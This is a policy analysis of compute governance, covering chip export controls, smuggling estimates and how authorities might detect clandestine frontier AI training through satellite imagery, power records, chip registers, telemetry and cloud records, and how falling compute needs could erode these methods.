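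Chip controls have one advantage over CoCom's controls on milling machines. Eight milling machines were enough to equip a shipyard and could stay in use for decades, so a single successful fraud did lasting harm. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a developer must replace them every few years to keep up with competitors. A smuggler must therefore succeed many times, and each shipment is another chance for someone to notice.

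### Denying a rival and stopping everyone

American export controls are meant to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. They can succeed even if hundreds of thousands of chips get through, provided American companies have many more. Policing clandestine training is harder, because one hidden cluster may be enough to produce the forbidden model. The estimated smuggled stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100s each, though it is probably spread across many smaller groups. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

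The two tasks also need different information. If 660,000 is 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents. An international register that missed only 1 per cent would omit 220,000, enough for two large clusters. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the same percentage error would leave out more computing power every year. But inspectors could concentrate on large groups of chips, because a few hundred missing ones could not train a leading model. Large groups also need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

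A register of this kind would make good use of the chokepoint, because only a few governments would need to order a handful of companies to report every sale. But it would start late, with millions of chips already in use, and would miss Chinese production unless Beijing took part. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates has been smuggled in total.

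Export controls also do nothing to stop a developer that is entitled to its chips. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers from the new licences in Malaysia and the other four countries, as long as their suppliers report the sales. A company in Texas that wanted to train a forbidden model would not need an export licence, so ordinary law enforcement would have to stop it. If the project belonged to the American government, Taiwan could in theory refuse to make the chips, but Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence.

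## Detecting clandestine training as its cost falls

An authority that wants to stop forbidden training everywhere, rather than keep one rival short of chips, has to find every cluster that could do it. A hidden project must buy chips, power and cool them, and employ people who may talk, and investigators can look for signs of each. Smaller projects leave fewer signs. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing every year, so a search that finds today's largest runs may miss a smaller run that achieves the same result a few years later.

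### From chips to training compute

A run's training compute is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rating, 10,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and 16 would perform about 5 × 10^22.

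*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until they can make it safe. The table converts the thresholds into numbers of chips.

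| Training compute | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Rules and proposals that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | MIRI's draft treaty bans training above it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties; another proposed treaty bans training above it |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | A California law requires safety disclosures and incident reports |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | Two proposals ban training above it and require licences from 10^25 |

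MIRI's treaty would also have a coalition led by the United States and China register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). At the assumed speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the owner of one unregistered cluster could not break the ban in any useful time, though the owner of many might.

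### Heat, power and satellite images

Analysts who search satellite images for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Such a cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but normally needs cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. The cooling units for a 1,000-chip cluster resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-chip cluster fits in a shipping container.

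The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, whose author wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

Electricity records would be more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could check them one by one. They would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which use power just as steadily. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much.

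Electricity use is more informative once investigators know where a data centre is. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using a site's energy use to estimate its computing. Ten megawatts for 90 days is 21.6 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations on the assumptions above. The estimate is an upper limit on the site's computing, but investigators can't use it to tell a forbidden training run from lawful work.

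All of this assumes that the operator doesn't try to hide. If the operator does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Satellite searches are therefore much better suited to a limit of 10^26 FLOP than to MIRI's limit of 10^24, which 320 chips could reach in 90 days. Even the higher limit could be evaded, because 10,000 chips could reach it in about 290 days.

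### Records of who owns the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because distributed training may let developers use many buildings to train one model. Inspectors could start without new technology by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They would need the host government's permission.

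Using public records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million. A million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000, so today's public records cannot rule out a hidden project as large as those of the leading laboratories. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

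If governments also registered every new chip, the hidden stock would stop growing and slowly become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think an agreement would be most likely to fail at finding the chips that owners already had when it began.

Inspectors who have found a cluster still need to know what it is doing. One method is compute accounting, in which the owner declares every job, inspectors rerun some of them, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Compute accounting gets harder as the owner gets larger. A company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so if inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of its chip time, the unexplained time is enough for a run three times MIRI's limit. Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets.

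Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a program that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguised training when the developer knew how the program worked and used a disguise that was new to it. It caught over 99 per cent of disguised training spread across several chips, but none of these runs used more than eight.

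False alarms could be a bigger burden. The program wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that were not training. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were training, it would flag about 99 of them and about 300 others, and someone would have to check them all.

The results also depend on the owner being unable to falsify the readings, which today's chips cannot guarantee. Experts disagree widely about whether future chips could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for checks rival states would accept range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

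### Runs split across cloud accounts

A developer who rents chips doesn't have to build a data centre that analysts could find. To stay under a reporting threshold, the developer could divide one training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

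Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies rent out enough chips to train a leading model. These companies would know who their customers were, measure each job and share records of the large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Developers would want their model within about 18 months. The search would then work like this:

1. The cloud company compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job over all three counts as training, and a job over only one or two counts as possible training.
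2. The company or regulator adds up each customer's suspected jobs. These include jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
3. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it in time, an inspector investigates.

The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a divided training run still exceed the limit. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

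The researchers argue that a search of cloud records could find a divided training run because dividing a run doesn't reduce the total computing it needs, and a developer who disguises a job can only add activity to it. They found one way the search could fail: the pieces might be able to train with almost no exchange of data. They reasoned through these cases but did not test the method on real cloud records, and it still depends on cloud companies recognizing front companies.

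American law may also limit what the government can ask of cloud companies. According to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, cloud companies use encryption and contracts to limit their access to customers' data. If they monitored customers without a reason of their own, a court might treat them as agents of the government, and constitutional limits on searches would apply. Seferis and Fist's method avoids some of the difficulty because it uses measurements of a job rather than its contents.

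The UN board describes a simpler arrangement for large training runs. A developer would notify a government or international body beforehand, and the cloud company would check the notice before supplying the chips. The check wouldn't catch someone who lied about the purpose of a job, but a very large job without a notice would stand out.

### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether distributed training could defeat limits on cluster size. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, links the sites by ordinary Internet connections and trains for up to two years. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments, and Rahman did not train a model this way.

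He estimates that the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, about $31 million for 10^25 and about $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, spreading the work out costs roughly three times as much as doing it in one place. It also produces a worse model, and the $3.8 billion run would only match a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a single, well-planned site. Only governments or very rich companies could therefore afford a hidden project at the level of the largest runs, but many organisations could afford to break MIRI's limit.

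The estimates become less reliable as the runs get larger. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the largest case in the simulation. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough text to train on without repetition and that every site finishes its work on time. He argues that the conclusion about thresholds would still hold if the run lasted only six months.

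Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist about whether data traffic would reveal such a run. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave enough for a cloud company to notice, since a normal training job sends nothing to the outside world. Rahman expects Internet providers to detect almost nothing. Both views could be right, because a cloud company knows what its customer's machines are doing, while an Internet provider handles encrypted traffic from millions of homes and offices. A developer who owns the chips would need to avoid detection only by the Internet provider.

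Rahman rated several countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
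| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on Internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of Internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

MIRI has since changed its draft to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that a hidden project would then need about five times as many sites, and that a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's post says the cost would nearly double. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, because each needs equipment, premises and technicians.

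### Insiders and inspectors

An employee can report a project that is too small for satellites to find. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, a case the bank settled for $415 million in 2016. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, but it does not cover unauthorised training.

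Rewards work best where informants can safely contact the authorities. Someone who reported a secret government project they worked on would risk prison or worse, which explains why Rahman rates this method low against states. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview AI staff, so that talking to an inspector does not by itself mark anyone as an informer.

Arms control offers decades of experience with inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. In treaties among many, permanent organisations supplied the inspectors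 almost half the time, and these organisations also made far more use of remote monitoring. The paper recommends a new organisation for AI that would continuously monitor electricity and chip sales and visit suspicious sites.

They also found a political weakness in short-notice inspections, which governments have historically not demanded when the suspect had a powerful ally. They would have a sudden unexplained change in computing trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation.

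AI would be harder to inspect than most weapons because the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas missile inspectors knew what a missile looked like. Inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire and keep people who understood the systems they inspected. It would also have to revise its rules constantly, because AI changes within months.

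### When the same result needs fewer chips

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that the same level of ability takes a sixth of the compute. To compare models that had taken different tests, they placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. One number can't capture everything, and Claude models did better on a programming test than the scale predicted and worse on one that used images. An earlier estimate, which Rahman and Seferis and Fist both use, put the improvement at threefold a year.

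Under the assumptions at the start of this section, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same result takes 32,000/g^t chips after t years. The table shows how long it would take for clusters of different sizes to become sufficient. The last column uses the rate of improvement Rahman assumes under a treaty that suppressed most AI research.

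| Cluster | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 8 months | 13 months | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 100 H100s | 3.2 years | 5.3 years | 14 years |
| 16 H100s | 4.2 years | 6.9 years | 19 years |

If the number of chips needed for training fell sixfold each year, satellite searches would become unreliable within a year, and a cluster too small for MIRI's register would be enough after about four. If the number fell 1.5-fold each year, reaching that second point would take almost two decades. How long these methods would work therefore depends much more on how fast the number falls than on its exact value today.

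A developer could also train for longer, but when methods are improving quickly, a long run falls behind one that starts later with better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At current rates, including threefold gains in efficiency, T is about four and a half months. Under the treaty's slower rates, it is about two years. A treaty that slowed AI research would make longer hidden runs worthwhile, but would also give investigators more time to find them.

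The starting figure of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far less, according to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied to individual models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

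Neither gave figures for particular models. If one of them had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10,000 H100s could have done it in 90 days, so a hidden copy of the project would already be at the limit of what satellite searches can find. In the table's sixfold column, the time until 16 chips were enough would fall from 4.2 years to about 3.6.

The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, among the year's strongest, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and would still take about 10^26 with newer methods. If so, a hidden project would now need roughly 32,000 H100s for 90 days to match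 it.

### Lowering the threshold

Regulators can lower a compute threshold as methods improve, and Seferis and Fist recommend regular reviews for this purpose. To keep up with a sixfold improvement each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 5 × 10^23 after three.

Each reduction in the limit brings more people under the rules. The data centre estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite imply that lowering the inspection threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would multiply the number of sites to check by between 8 and 90. Sixteen H100s cost about $400,000 at the price Rahman uses, so MIRI's limit already covers some universities and medium-sized companies. Lower limits also make satellite images less useful, leaving authorities to rely on chip records and informants.

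Governments may not agree to lower a threshold just because the technology has changed. *The LLM Mirage* argues that a rule based on compute is easy to renegotiate because the government has never defined the harm it wants to prevent. Officials can therefore weaken the rule for commercial reasons without breaching any stated standard. The article also points out that some dangerous systems are far below any threshold. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small computers much weaker than a data-centre chip. Lowering a threshold for general-purpose models would never catch these, so limits on training compute can only be part of a policy on military AI.

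### What a small project would lack

The frontier also keeps advancing. The charts Anthropic published in December include three models it had not released, and the one from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. If this continues, a hidden group that in 2030 matched the best public model of 2026 would face defenders with tools four years more advanced. That would help against cyberattacks, where defenders can use stronger models to find and fix flaws first. It would help less if the group wanted to make a biological weapon, because defenders having a better model doesn't make a pathogen less deadly. A treaty that froze the frontier would also give up this advantage, although it would leave time to prepare other defences.

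Efficiency gains may not carry over to very small runs. Kimi K3's weights alone would need more than twice the memory of 16 H100s, and training a model takes more memory than running it. A group with 16 chips would need a much smaller model of equal ability, and nobody has shown that developers can cut the compute for a given result 2,000-fold while also shrinking the model enough to fit.

Large laboratories use compute to discover better methods as well as to train the final model. Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in ability, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a laboratory divides its compute among its activities as one of three measures the public should see. A group with a few hundred chips could run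 few experiments of its own, so it would fall behind unless it could copy other people's methods.

How easily a hidden project could copy other developers' advances depends partly on policy. One proposal for slowing AI, known as Plan A, would make developers publish their advances, on the assumption that authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If small, unmonitored clusters were enough, publication would help hidden projects. Governments could try to keep methods secret, but they would face the same obstacles as the officials who tried to restrict encryption research.

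Running a model on a large scale also takes many chips. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute a developer uses to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of what it used for training. A company that secretly trained a model to serve millions of customers would need a large cluster to run it, and the customers would know that the model existed. A government that wanted thousands of automated researchers working around the clock would also need many chips. But a group looking for a weakness in one power grid might need only a few copies of the model, and could run them on the machines it had used for training.
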